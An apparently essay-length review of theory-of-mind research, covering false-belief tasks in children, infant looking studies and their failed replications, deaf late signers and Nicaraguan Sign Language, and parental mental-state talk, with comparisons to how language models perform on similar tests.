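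Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues explain these errors pragmatically, by what children think the experimenter means. Maxi has seen the chocolate moved, and everyone knows where it is, so asking where he will look seems pointless. A three-year-old answers anyway, but a child who has just learned that people can be mistaken may suspect a trick and look for a less obvious answer. Rakoczy's group found that the errors largely disappeared when they made the question less odd. On this view, the children understand belief and fail the true-belief task because of an unnoticed demand. A low true-belief score is therefore not enough to conclude that a child passed the false-belief task by luck or by following a rule.

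### Hidden abilities and lucky biases in models

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines often confuse performance with competence. A machine may fail because of a limit unrelated to the ability being tested, or succeed because it does not share a human limit. He recommended giving people and machines similar constraints, or adapting the task to each. For example, researchers can show people a picture very briefly if the machine gets only one quick pass over it.

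Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024) applied this idea to language models. They tested the same abilities in more demanding ways, such as asking a model whether a sentence was grammatical, and less demanding ways, such as comparing the probabilities it gave to a grammatical and an ungrammatical version. Models did worse on the more demanding tests, and the gap was larger for models with fewer parameters or less training data. The tasks covered grammar, word prediction and reasoning, not theory of mind, but the result supports the concern that small models may fail a false-belief test only because of the question format.

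James Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that language models both failed and passed a faux pas test for the wrong reason. In a typical story, Lisa visits Jill's new home and calls the curtains horrible, not knowing that Jill has just bought them. The test asks whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 scored below people, while Meta's open-weight model LLaMA2-70B scored above them. GPT-4 usually recognised that the remark was hurtful but replied that the story did not say what Lisa knew. When the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that she knew or did not know, GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

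The researchers then wrote versions in which the speaker probably did know, and others that gave no hint. LLaMA2-70B tended to answer that the speaker did not know in these versions too, so its high score came from a bias towards ignorance that matched the right answer in the original test. GPT-4's low score came from its tendency not to commit to an answer, possibly because its developers had trained it to avoid unsupported claims. Both models are now old, but ranking them by their original scores would still place LLaMA2-70B's bias above GPT-4's ability to infer what the speaker knew.

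### What written reasoning changes

Written reasoning could help models deal with such demands. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini, and Claude with and without written reasoning. All of them solved the ordinary Sally–Anne stories, even Claude without reasoning. Differences appeared in seven new stories based on alterations that had misled GPT-3. In one, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude said Jake believed the box contained shoes, but corrected itself when asked why. When two stories that no model solved are excluded, Claude earned 100% of the points with reasoning and 70% without it.

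de Haan and colleagues infer that reasoning makes models more reliable at using abilities they already have, instead of giving them a new kind of theory of mind. Claude's correction is a good example of a competence that the first answer hid. The evidence is thin, with only two questions per story and only one model tested both ways. Switching off reasoning also does not turn Claude back into its base model, so the comparison cannot show what the training for reasoning added.

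The failures on the two unsolved stories are hard to interpret. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu returns, he should see it there. All the models answered that he would look on the chest, and Claude classified the story as a "classic false belief task" in its reasoning. In the other, Lin moves the flower from a transparent bag to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 scored any points, getting half of them. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble picturing the scene. The models may also have applied a familiar solution without checking whether it fitted. But the stories also include the line that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room", which makes the models' answer more reasonable than its score suggests. The study reports no human scores for comparison.

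### Which human demands apply to models

Inhibition has a partial counterpart in language models, because a model has to give a well-supported wrong continuation a lower probability than the right one. The counterpart is only partial because a model cannot see for itself where the flower really is, and it has no control system that matures separately from the rest of it. For a young child, the wrong answer is usually the object's real location. For a model, it can be the place the text mentioned last, a misleading label or the standard solution to a famous puzzle. That standard solution favours the false-belief answer, so it may be harder for a model to recognise that Adu can see the flower than to solve the original story. This may contribute to some reasoning models' poor scores on true-belief questions.

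Working memory matters differently for a model because the story remains in its input. The model still has to work out who saw what, and it can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token. Written reasoning gives it more steps and lets it store intermediate results as text, as a child might on a notepad. Researchers who switch off written reasoning therefore remove these aids as well as an explanation.

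Hu and Frank's results show that understanding the question and answering in the right form are demands on models as well as children. Tiredness, shyness and difficulty pointing have no obvious counterpart in a model, so a test for models can drop some of the controls that children need. It should still compare different answer formats and include stories in which the familiar answer is clearly wrong. People should answer questions about the same stories, so that researchers can tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the wording.

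## Infants' looking behaviour and the two-systems account

A test that asks no questions avoids several of the demands that make Sally's story hard for three-year-olds. Psychologists cannot question infants, so they measure where infants look and for how long. From 2005 onwards, these measures seemed to show that children track false beliefs more than two years before they pass the standard task.

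### Two ways of measuring looking

The violation-of-expectation method relies on infants' tendency to look longer at events that surprise them. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon applied it to false belief in 2005, with 15-month-olds. A woman hid a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and later reached into that box, as if to get it. The toy then moved to a yellow box, either in front of her or while she could not see it. Finally, she reached into one of the boxes and kept still while observers timed how long the infant looked. If she had missed the move, infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, even though the toy was there. If she had seen the move, they looked longer when she reached into the green box.

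Anticipatory looking is where a child looks before someone acts. Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) measured it in 25-month-olds in *Action Anticipation Through Attribution of False Belief by 2-Year-Olds*. The procedure, as Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) describe it in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, has three steps:

1. A woman sits behind a panel with two windows, each above a box. A puppet hides a ball in the left-hand box. The windows light up, a chime sounds, and soon afterwards the woman reaches through the left-hand window.
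2. The same thing happens on the other side. The researchers keep only the children who look towards the correct window before she reaches, because these children seem to be predicting what she will do.
3. In the test, a phone rings and the woman turns away. While she is not looking, the puppet takes the ball away altogether. She turns back, the lights and chime come on, and the film freezes. The researchers record which window the child looks at first.

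The test had two versions, FB1 and FB2. In FB1, the woman sees the ball go into the left-hand box and then into the right-hand one before she turns away, so she should reach to the right. In FB2, she turns away after the ball has gone into the left-hand box, so she should reach to the left. A child who looks at the ball's last location gets FB1 right and FB2 wrong. Southgate and colleagues tested 36 children and analysed data from 20, ten in each version. Most of those 20 looked first towards the window that matched the woman's false belief.

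### The argument against a role for language

Researchers used these findings to argue that theory of mind does not depend on language:

1. Infants' looking shows that they track false beliefs.
2. Infants have very little language.
3. Therefore children can have a theory of mind without language.

If the argument succeeds, language is not necessary for theory of mind. Exposure to language might still be sufficient, which is what matters for a model trained on text. But the argument would weaken one reason for expecting text to be enough, which is that children acquire theory of mind from language.

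The second premise is more plausible for Onishi and Baillargeon's 15-month-olds than for Southgate's two-year-olds. In an experiment from Lucie Zimmer's dissertation, toddlers saw two characters, each indicating a different box. A narrator said that one character "knows" an object is in his box and that the other "thinks" it is in his own. The 199 children tested at 27 months looked more at the box of the character who "knows", although the preference switched after the narrator asked where the object was. Some children of the age Southgate tested may therefore already understand a little of the language of belief.

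### Failed replications

The first premise has a more serious problem, because other researchers have often failed to replicate the results it depends on. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) first tested 48 two- and three-year-olds on FB2. Only 20 met the criteria for inclusion, and seven of these looked first at the correct window. A preregistered experiment with 78 children aged 25 months also failed to replicate the original result, but one with 115 adults succeeded. In every group, surprisingly many participants did not anticipate correctly even in the practice trials, where the woman knew where the ball was.

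Kampis and colleagues, who included two of the original authors, came closest to repeating the 2007 study exactly. They tested 160 children in Copenhagen and Budapest with almost the same films. They excluded 70 children, mostly for inattention. Of the remaining 90, 49 looked to the correct side in the second practice trial. Only those 49 counted towards the test result, and 22 of them (45%) looked to the correct side, which is no different from chance.

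The practice trials also cast doubt on the original result. In 2007, 20 of 31 children looked towards the correct window in these trials, which would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The criterion may therefore not have selected children who were predicting anything. Kampis and colleagues concluded that the 2007 result should no longer serve as evidence for false-belief attribution at this age. They also warned against taking their own result as evidence that two-year-olds lack the ability. If a film does not get children to predict an action when no false belief is involved, their failure in the false-belief test is not evidence about whether they can attribute false beliefs.

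A single trial is a poor measure of any child, so Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues developed a task with six trials of each of two versions, FB1 and FB2. In 2017 they reported that 57 three- and four-year-olds looked at the correct place 54% of the time, slightly but reliably above chance. Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*, used the same films with 185 children, testing 173 of them at 27 months, 142 at 36 months and 71 at 52 months. When both versions were combined, the children did not score above chance at any age. They scored above chance in FB1 and below it in FB2, as expected if they looked at the last place the object had been.

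Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy (2019), in *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated*, tested this explanation by adding a version in which the woman watches everything, including the removal of the ball. She then has no reason to reach anywhere. Someone who follows the ball should still look at the second box, its last location. Each version had 25 adults and 25 children:

| Version | Prediction from belief | Prediction from the ball's last location | Adults looked longer at | Children aged 4½ to 5½ looked longer at |
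|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB1 | Second box | Second box | Neither | Neither |
| FB2 | First box | Second box | First box | Neither |
| Woman sees everything | Neither | Second box | Second box | Second box |

Following the ball explains the bottom row but not the adults' result in FB2, which only belief tracking predicts. Neither explanation accounts for the whole table. Many children of this age pass the spoken false-belief task, so these films are probably a poor measure of their understanding. Wang and Leslie similarly found in 2016 that even adults did not look at the right place if the object stayed in the scene, although they surely knew where the woman would reach.

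The violation-of-expectation results have held up somewhat better. A 2019 meta-analysis by Pamela Barone and colleagues found stronger effects with this method than with anticipatory looking or with tasks where children interact with the experimenter. It also found that the positive results came mainly from early studies with few infants, which often means the published effects are too large. Later attempts to get violation-of-expectation results with new materials have mostly failed.

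Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, defends the claim that children understand false beliefs early by questioning the scenes used to test them. Toddlers have little reason to care what a stranger looking for an object believes. Beliefs matter more when judging someone who throws away a bag with another person's lunch in it, because she was cruel if she knew about the lunch but made a mistake if she thought the bag was empty. Woo found that toddlers took agents' false beliefs into account when choosing which agent they preferred. This is a reasonable explanation for some of the failed replications, but it does not make the original results more reliable.

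### ManyBabies 2 and knowledge before belief

The ManyBabies 2 consortium, which includes both researchers who believe in early false-belief understanding and researchers who doubt it, began with the simpler distinction between knowledge and ignorance. Its first study, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, uses a cartoon chase. The character being chased runs through an opaque tunnel with two exits, hides in the box at one exit, then moves to the box at the other. The chaser then enters the tunnel, and the researchers record which exit the viewer watches. In the knowledge condition, the chaser has seen where the other character is hiding. In the ignorance condition, the chaser left before the other character came out of the tunnel and returned after it had reached its final hiding place.

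The 703 adults looked more at the exit leading to the hidden character when the chaser knew where the character was. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, favoured that exit in both conditions, but more strongly when the chaser did not know. For looking time, the data were about 21 times as likely under a model that included a difference between the conditions as under one that did not. The toddlers therefore responded to something in the films, but in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Zimmer, one of the researchers, suspects that the films themselves are responsible, because the chaser stays away longer in the ignorance condition and the events may be too complicated for toddlers.

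The adults' success shows that the films can reveal whether a viewer tracks knowledge. But adults can describe the events to themselves in words, so their looking is not evidence that viewers can track knowledge without language. Lancaster University's repository still listed the study as an unrefereed preprint in February 2026.

Starting with knowledge also fits a 2021 proposal by Jonathan Phillips and colleagues that people attribute knowledge earlier in development than belief, and do not build the idea of knowledge out of the idea of belief. Only attributing a false belief requires the observer to represent a situation that does not exist. The proposal would explain why chimpanzees passed tests of what a rival had seen long before any ape passed a test of false belief.

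ManyBabies 2 does not support the proposal, because if toddlers find knowledge easy, they should have distinguished it from ignorance in the chase. Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, obtained results that fit it better. They told 81 three- and four-year-olds about a toy bear that lives in a house with two slides, each leading to a box. An experimenter puts food in one box, and a puppet moves it to the other. The bear then announces that she is coming down, and the child has to catch her.

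When the bear had seen everything, 77% of children looked first towards the box with the food. This fell to 43% when she had seen only where the food was at first, and to 51% when she had seen neither step. The last two figures do not differ reliably, and neither differs from chance. A child who attributed a false belief to the bear should have looked towards the empty box when the bear had seen the food go in there. Most children may have noticed only that the bear lacked information. However, in both of these conditions the experimenter said that the bear had not seen what the puppet did, which may have made the conditions seem more alike.

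### Two systems for tracking minds

The argument's conclusion also requires that infants' looking and four-year-olds' answers reflect the same ability. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that they reflect two different systems. In their account, infants have an efficient system that works without language, and adults keep it. A second, more flexible system develops during the preschool years and depends on language and executive function. Infants could then succeed in looking tasks without having the concept of belief that older children use.

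The early system relies on a relation that Apperly and Butterfill call *registration*. Roughly, a person encounters an object when it is in view and near enough for her to act on. She registers it at a place if she encountered it there and has not encountered it anywhere else since. Maxi registers the chocolate in the blue cupboard, and an observer who tracks this will expect him to go there.

This takes little effort because the observer has to store only a person, an object and a place, and to update the place when the person next encounters the object. Reasoning about belief is not limited in this way, because Maxi's actions might depend on any of his other beliefs, for instance that his mother always finishes the chocolate. Apperly and Butterfill argue that a system can be fast only if it ignores most of these other beliefs.

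Registration links a person to an object, regardless of what the person takes that object to be. The early system should therefore fail when someone is wrong about an object's identity. Suppose a toy is blue on one side and red on the other. A man who doesn't know this sees the blue side go into box A, and later sees the red side travel from box A to box B. He should think there are two toys and look for the blue one in box A. But there is only one toy, and he last encountered it going into box B, so an observer who tracks registration will expect him to look there.

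Jason Low and Joseph Watts tested this prediction in 2013 with three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults. Participants' looking matched a man's false belief about an object's location but not his false belief about its identity, even though the older participants could say what he would do. This strongly supports the account if the success with location is real, because without that success, the failure with identity would not show a specific limit. But the success is doubtful, because a 2018 survey of 65 studies, including replications of Low and Watts, found more failures and partial successes than full successes.

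Baillargeon, Leslie and others who think infants already fully understand false beliefs attribute older children's failures to the demands of the tasks. They expect infants to understand mistakes about identity as well. Rose Scott and Baillargeon reported in 2009 that 18-month-olds expected a woman to mistake one toy penguin for another.

Perner and Ruffman's rule that people search where they last saw something uses nearly the same information as registration, so location tasks cannot distinguish the two. In 2011, Atsushi Senju and colleagues tried to rule out the rule by letting 18-month-olds try on either an opaque or a see-through blindfold. The infants then saw a woman wearing a blindfold while a ball was removed. Only those who had worn the opaque one looked as though they expected her to have missed this. The experiment used the same logic as the goggles test for apes, but it relied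 on an adapted version of Southgate's films.

Cecilia Heyes proposes that infants may look longer at a scene because its colours, shapes and movements differ more from what they remember, which requires no prediction about people. The phone in Southgate's films may distract the children as well as the woman, so that they remember best what happened before it rang. They would then look as if they were tracking her false belief in both FB1 and FB2, and the control for the ball's last location would not rule this explanation out.

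### What "implicit" means for a language model

Psychologists call the understanding that infants seem to show in these tasks "implicit". Applied to language models, the word can mean three different things:

- **Measured by looking:** the researcher scores where a child looks, not what she answers.
- **Asked without a belief verb:** the test says "John looks for the book in the" instead of "John thinks the book is in the".
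- **Answered without written reasoning:** the model gives its answer at once.

A test can be implicit in one of these ways but not in another. Barone and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adult gazed at the ceiling and wondered aloud where a woman would "think" her scissors were. The researchers measured looking, but the prompt contained a belief verb. The usual question about where Sally will look has no belief verb, but the child has to answer it. A model that completes "John thinks the book is in the" responds immediately, but the prompt explicitly mentions belief.

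A language model's probabilities resemble both looking measures. Before the next word appears, they show what the model expects, as anticipatory looking should in infants. Once the word appears, researchers can calculate its *surprisal*, −log₂ p, which is higher for less expected words and corresponds to looking time. In the earlier example, "box" had a probability of 0.08 and "basket" 0.02, so their surprisals are about 3.6 and 5.6. The difference of 2 equals the log-odds. For a single word, the two measures therefore always agree in a model, although they often disagree in infants.

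Researchers can also measure where children look without asking them to speak. Wendy Clements and Perner found in 1994 that many young three-year-olds looked at the place where a mouse falsely believed his cheese to be, but named the other place when asked. A language model's probabilities produce its answers, so they do not give researchers a similarly separate measure.

One could still compare the early system to a model answering without written reasoning, and the later system to the same model reasoning in text. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which makes its immediate answer fast and limited. Ackerman's finding that models kept track of knowledge far better with written reasoning fits the comparison. But infants have their early system before they have much language, while a model acquires both ways of answering from text. Many mechanisms are fast and limited,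 so speed alone would not show that a model relies on anything like registration.

The identity test would be more informative because the two-systems account predicts which questions a model should get wrong. If it answered immediately, a model that tracked only registration would succeed with Maxi's chocolate and fail with the two-coloured toy. Written reasoning should help mainly with the toy. The 192 passages that Trott and colleagues used concern only an object's location, so they cannot reveal this pattern.

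A written version of this test has to call the toy "blue" when it enters box A and "red" when it moves to B, so a model could choose A just because "blue" appeared near it. To check for this, the test would need a second story in which the man knows that the toy has two colours. He should then look in B, although the text still links "blue" with A.

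## What deaf children with late access to language show

The infant studies leave open whether children need language to develop a theory of mind. Deaf children provide more direct evidence, because many of them encounter a full language years later than hearing children do. About 90 to 95% of deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language (Gagne and Coppola, 2017, *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*), and few of these parents become fluent signers. Children who cannot hear enough speech to learn it may then not encounter a sign language until they start school. Psychologists call them late signers. Most of the other 5 to 10% are native signers, whose deaf parents sign with them from birth. Comparing late and native signers is a natural experiment on the effects of late access to language, since both groups are deaf.

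### Late signers and native signers

In 1995, Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal gave two versions of the Sally–Anne task to 26 severely or profoundly deaf Australian children aged 8 to 13 with normal non-verbal intelligence. Only 35% passed both versions, according to Meristo and Surian (2025) in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*. Two of the 26 had deaf parents who signed, and both did well.

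In 1999 Peterson and Siegal followed this up with three false-belief tasks and larger groups:

| Group | Children | Mean age | Tasks passed (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late signers | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Native signers | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Deaf children who used speech | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Hearing children | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

The late signers did worse than each of the other groups, including hearing children half their age. The deaf children who used speech had milder hearing loss, so they had probably heard more language early on. Teachers rated the language of the three deaf groups similarly, which suggests that the late signers' current language does not fully explain why they did worse, although a teacher's five-point rating is a coarse measure.

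A late signer might understand false beliefs but fail a test of them by misunderstanding the question. To reduce this problem, Woolfe, Want and Siegal used "thought pictures" in *Signposts to Development* (2002). In one such task, a boy fishing thinks he has caught a fish, but his line has hooked an old boot. The child points to the picture that shows what the boy is thinking. Late signers still did worse in two studies, with 100 and 39 participants, after the researchers accounted for syntax, spatial ability and executive function.

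Brenda Schick and colleagues (2007) also found that deaf children of deaf parents did as well as hearing children, while those with hearing parents were delayed. The children's vocabulary and their understanding of sentences such as "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket" both predicted their scores, even on tasks with few words. de Villiers and de Villiers infer that children need language to develop false-belief reasoning, not just to follow the classic tasks. The inference is reasonable, although a child can also silently use words to keep track of a story told in pictures.

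Hilary Richardson and colleagues (2020) scanned the brains of children aged 4 to 12 who were fluent in American Sign Language, including 12 who were first exposed to it up to seven years late. In older native signers, the right temporo-parietal junction responds more to stories about what people think than to other stories. In the 12 late signers, this selectivity was more like that of younger children with a similar amount of language experience. The measure does not require children to answer a false-belief question correctly, but it still depends on how well they followed the stories, which were in sign language.

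### Nicaraguan Sign Language

Late signers in Australia or Britain eventually join a community with a complete language, but the first deaf signers in Nicaragua had to create theirs. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, an expanded centre for special education in Managua brought together deaf children, who began to build a sign language among themselves. Children who arrived later learned it from them and made it more complex. Adults evidently did not acquire these additions, so the older signers' language represents an earlier stage (Kocab, Senghas and Snedeker, 2016, *Cognition*).

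Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, compared the cohort that created Nicaraguan Sign Language with the second cohort, which learned it from the first. Members of both cohorts had joined the signing community before age six, so the main difference between them was the language available when they arrived, rather than the age at which they began to sign.

The researchers measured vocabulary by counting the signs for mental states that the signers used when describing videos about what people believed or wanted. They tested false belief with a picture story, described in Scientific American, in which a toy is moved while a boy is away. The signer chooses between an ending in which the boy returns and looks under the bed, where he last saw the toy, and one in which he looks in its new location.

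At first, the older signers used few signs for mental states and did poorly on the false-belief test, even though they were adults. The younger signers used more of these signs and did better on the test. When Pyers and Senghas tested the signers again two years later, the older ones whose language had developed had also improved on the false-belief test.

This is unusually good evidence that language has an effect. The older signers were already adults, so maturation is unlikely to explain their improvement, and years of contact with other people had not been enough for them to pass false-belief tasks. Pyers and Senghas conclude that language learning drives the development of a mature theory of mind "over and above social experience". The claim about social experience is less secure, because signers whose language develops can also take part in more conversations. Signers who began to understand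 beliefs may also have found more use for mental-state signs, and two measurements taken two years apart cannot show which change came first. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* points out that these tasks also rely on language, so passing them is not the same as having a full theory of mind.

In 2006, Gary Morgan and Judy Kegl gave 22 other Nicaraguan signers a false-belief test that used thought pictures. Ten of the 11 who had learned the language before age ten passed, compared with 4 of the 11 who had learned it later. All 22 answered the true-belief questions correctly, so the late learners understood the task. When they retold a silent cartoon, they mentioned several types of mental state but often left out ignorance and deception. Learning language late seems to have affected some parts of theory of mind much more than others.

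### Adults without a shared language

Some deaf Nicaraguans never join the signing community and communicate with their hearing families through gestures they have invented. Researchers call these people homesigners. Gagne and Coppola tested four homesigners, aged 26 to 35, along with six signers from the first Nicaraguan cohort and eight hearing adults who spoke Spanish but had little or no schooling.

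The homesigners could say what someone across the table saw, and three of the four could also work out how an object looked from that side. All four passed a version of the photograph test that Bloom and German discuss. They said that a picture of a toy duck would still show the duck after a truck had taken the duck's place. They could therefore set aside what was in front of them and report how things had been earlier. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, also report that adult homesigners succeed at visual perspective-taking but show limited understanding of false belief.

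Gagne and Coppola used a false-belief test without stories. Each participant saw plates with one, two and four biscuits, chose the plate with four, and discovered that those biscuits were ceramic. Later the participant predicted which plate a newcomer would choose. The correct answer was the plate of ceramic biscuits, because the newcomer would be fooled too. The homesigners did worse than both other groups on false-belief tests of this type, despite a lifetime of watching how people behave.

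With only four homesigners, the result is suggestive at best. Some people in both comparison groups also failed. The Spanish speakers had heard a full language from birth, so language alone did not guarantee success on this test. Gagne and Coppola accept that education could explain part of the difference.

### Cochlear implants

A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve directly, which allows many deaf children to learn speech. If late language causes the delay in theory of mind, children who receive implants early should have a smaller delay.

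The results described by Meristo and Surian partly fit this. In 2004 Peterson tested 13 children who had received implants between the ages of two and five. Only 8% passed all the false-belief tasks, compared with 71% of hearing preschoolers who were about three years younger. In a later study of 25 children who had received implants by 18 months, 60% passed a change-of-location task, compared with 68% of hearing children of the same age. But that study used no control questions, and many children in both groups may have been guessing.

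Agnieszka Pluta and colleagues tested deaf and hearing children's understanding of false beliefs using cartoons with little language. Children aged four and five who had implants averaged 0.88 correct answers out of four, against 2.09 for hearing children. At six to eight, the averages were 2.08 and 3.00. This difference was not significant, but the gap had narrowed only from 1.21 to 0.92, so the study is weak evidence that children with implants catch up as they get older. The age at which they received their implants was not significantly related to their false-belief scores.

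Meristo, Surian and Strid (2024), in *False belief understanding in deaf children*, suggest that children with implants may pass the usual false-belief task by relying on its spoken story. Twelve such children, aged about four to eight, did better than chance when an experimenter told the story with dolls, but not when researchers tracked where they looked during a silent film or asked them to choose the last card of a picture story. However, hearing children did only slightly better on the card task, averaging 1.94 out of 3 compared with 1.75 for the children with implants, and guessing would average 1.5. The argument therefore depends mainly on the film, for which only eight children with implants had usable data, and other researchers have struggled to replicate results from this type of measure.

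### Doubts about the comparisons

*Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (Martín, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 97 papers. Of the 88 that compared deaf and hearing participants, 57 found that hearing participants did better, and the other 31 found no difference or mixed results. Children with deaf parents or early access to language generally did better than other deaf children. The reviewers judged 49% of the papers to be at high risk of bias and only 21% to be at low risk. Only two papers reported checking before the test that hearing devices worked. Some experimenters used interpreters, which forces a deaf child to look back and forth between the interpreter and the toys.

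Meristo and Surian also note that researchers handle control questions differently. Some exclude children who fail them, some give these children zero for false belief, and others ask none. A zero may therefore mean that the child lost track of where the object was. Peterson and Wellman found that deaf children who failed the standard tasks could often explain why someone had acted on a false belief, so their scores may understate what they know.

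The same problem affects the evidence that differences last into adulthood. Marc Marschark and colleagues tested 94 deaf and 41 hearing college students on sarcasm, beliefs about beliefs, and people who deceive by telling the truth. Hearing students did better on all three, but they also did better on the control questions for the first two. The test was probably written, which may have put deaf students at a disadvantage. Neither the age at which deaf students learned to sign nor their use of implants predicted their scores. Late language alone cannot easily explain why the nine native signers did no better than the other deaf students.

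### What late signers miss

At least four things could explain why late signers fall behind:

- **Vocabulary.** Without a word such as "think", a child may find it harder to notice what different cases of thinking have in common. The Nicaraguan results fit this, because false-belief scores rose along with the use of mental-state signs.
- **Syntax.** "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket" can be true even when the marble is elsewhere. Linguists call the clause after "thinks" a sentential complement, and a child who understands it has a way to represent a false belief. According to lecture slides from UC Irvine, a 2003 study by de Villiers and de Villiers found that producing such sentences predicted deaf children's scores better than general language ability did. Woolfe and colleagues found a deficit even after considering syntax, but a general syntax score might not capture complements.
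- **Conversation about minds.** Hearing mothers mention mental states less often to deaf children than to hearing children. Martín and colleagues describe a study in which the deaf children who did poorly on false belief had mothers who used fewer and less varied mental-state words.
- **Interaction in general.** Hearing parents often try to attract a deaf child's attention by voice. This makes joint attention harder, meaning that parent and child attend to the same thing and each knows that the other does. The child may therefore miss many exchanges that involve no talk of beliefs.

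A 2007 study of schools in Estonia and Sweden, led by Marek Meristo, gives some support to the idea that conversation helps children develop theory of mind. It included 24 native signers, who had learned to sign from birth. The 11 in bilingual schools, which used both sign and speech, averaged 6.59 out of 8 on a set of theory-of-mind tasks. The 13 in schools that relied on speech averaged 4.46, about the same as late signers. Differences in early language cannot easily explain this gap, but the second group probably had fewer conversations at school that they could follow. However, the children were not assigned to schools at random, so their families or the teaching may have differed in other ways.

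The homesigners had active social lives and still did poorly, which suggests that general interaction isn't the whole explanation. It could still be part of the explanation, because their families never fully shared their gestures. Late language can also hold back executive function, which could lower false-belief scores indirectly. The cause of a child's deafness may itself affect the brain, just as the cause of blindness seems to matter for blind children's theory of mind. Meristo and Surian found no study of deaf children that separated the effects of the cause of deafness from those of experience.

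### From needing language to language being enough

Even if late language causes the delay, this shows only that language matters for human children developing on the normal timetable. Saying that language is "needed" may be too strong, because about a third of the children in Peterson and Siegal's first study passed despite late access to it, as did 4 of the 11 late learners in Nicaragua. The evidence that people always need language comes largely from a handful of homesigners.

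These comparisons don't settle whether text is enough for a language model. They can show that lacking language harms theory of mind, but not that language alone would produce it. Late signers lacked a language and many of the conversations that come with one, while native signers had both. Homesigners had company but no shared language. No group had language without people, which is roughly the position of a base model. The native signers in speech-based schools suggest that language alone might not be enough, because they had a full language and still scored well below their peers in bilingual schools.

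The evidence also doesn't establish how conversation helps a child. Meristo and Surian discuss the possibility that it triggers an inborn ability. Text could not do this for a language model that has no such ability. They also consider the view that children build the concept of belief from what people say about their differing perspectives, and a model might learn something similar from text. Both accounts predict that late signers will be delayed, so we can't use the delay to decide between them.

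## Talk about mental states and how children learn verbs such as "think"

Most hearing children learn a full language early, but some hear much more talk about minds than others. Comparing these children can help researchers separate the effects of conversation from those of language, and test whether talk about minds helps children understand false beliefs.

### What children hear

Verbs for believing are rare in speech to young children, at least in Mandarin. Huang, White and colleagues, in *Syntactic bootstrapping attitude verbs despite impoverished morphosyntax*, searched about 117,000 utterances that Mandarin-speaking children had heard. The verb *yao* ("want") introduced a clause about once in 60 utterances, *zhidao* ("know") once in 500, *juede* ("feel" or "think") once in 1,600, and *yiwei* ("wrongly think") once in 4,500. These counts leave out *xiang*, which can mean "think" or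 "want".

English-speaking parents talk about thinking more often, but much of this talk consists of the phrase "I think". Thomsen, Kandemirci and colleagues found in *Do complement clauses with first- or third-person perspective support false-belief reasoning?* that English-speaking adults used such first-person phrases with children much more than third-person ones. A mother who says "I think it's time for bed" is hardly telling her child about her beliefs. "Grandma thinks it's Tuesday" is more informative, especially if the child knows it's Wednesday and can see that Grandma's belief is false.

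In *The Relation between Children's and Mothers' Mental State Language and Theory-of-Mind Understanding* (2002), Ted Ruffman, Lance Slade and Elena Crowe had mothers describe pictures to 82 children on three occasions over a year. Mothers who mentioned mental states more at first tended to have children with better theory-of-mind scores later, even after the researchers accounted for the children's earlier scores and language ability. Children's early scores did not predict how their mothers talked later, which makes it less likely that the mothers were simply responding to children who already understood minds. The results don't rule out a common cause, such as shared genes.

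Later research suggests that any effect is small. *Family Correlates of False Belief Understanding in Early Childhood*, a meta-analysis of 93 studies, reports a modest association between parents' mental-state talk and children's false-belief scores, though the association remained after accounting for verbal ability. The kind of talk also seems to matter. In *Mind what mother says* (2007), 30 mothers told their preschoolers stories from wordless picture books. Children's scores were related to how often their mothers explained or contrasted what characters thought or knew, but not to how often their mothers merely mentioned it.

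Children's own language is more closely related to their understanding of false beliefs. In 2007, Karen Milligan, Janet Astington and Lisa Ain Dack combined 104 studies of 8,891 children under seven. They found a correlation of 0.43 between language and false-belief scores, or 0.31 after accounting for age, so language explained about 18% and 10% of the differences in those scores, respectively. Early language also predicted later false-belief understanding better than early false-belief understanding predicted later language.

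### Sentences that are true about something false

According to *Language and theory of mind in autism spectrum disorder*, Jill de Villiers proposes that children who have learned the syntax and meaning of sentential complements, such as "it's Tuesday" in "Grandma thinks it's Tuesday", have a new capacity for representing false beliefs. The whole sentence can be true on a Wednesday, unlike "Grandma stayed in because it's Tuesday".

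Children might first learn this grammar from verbs of saying, before they understand belief. If a boy with dirty hands says that he has washed them, his sister can hear what he said and see that it is false. She could then extend the pattern from "says" to "thinks". In 2002, de Villiers and Jennie Pyers reported that English-speaking children's understanding of complements after both kinds of verb predicted their later false-belief scores. Recordings of everyday speech also fit the proposal. *Children's Sentential Complement Use Leads the Theory of Mind Development Period* reports that children's use of complements increases just before the age at which theory of mind typically develops, then levels off. But parents' speech follows a similar pattern, so the recordings cannot separate the effect of grammar from that of what parents talk about.

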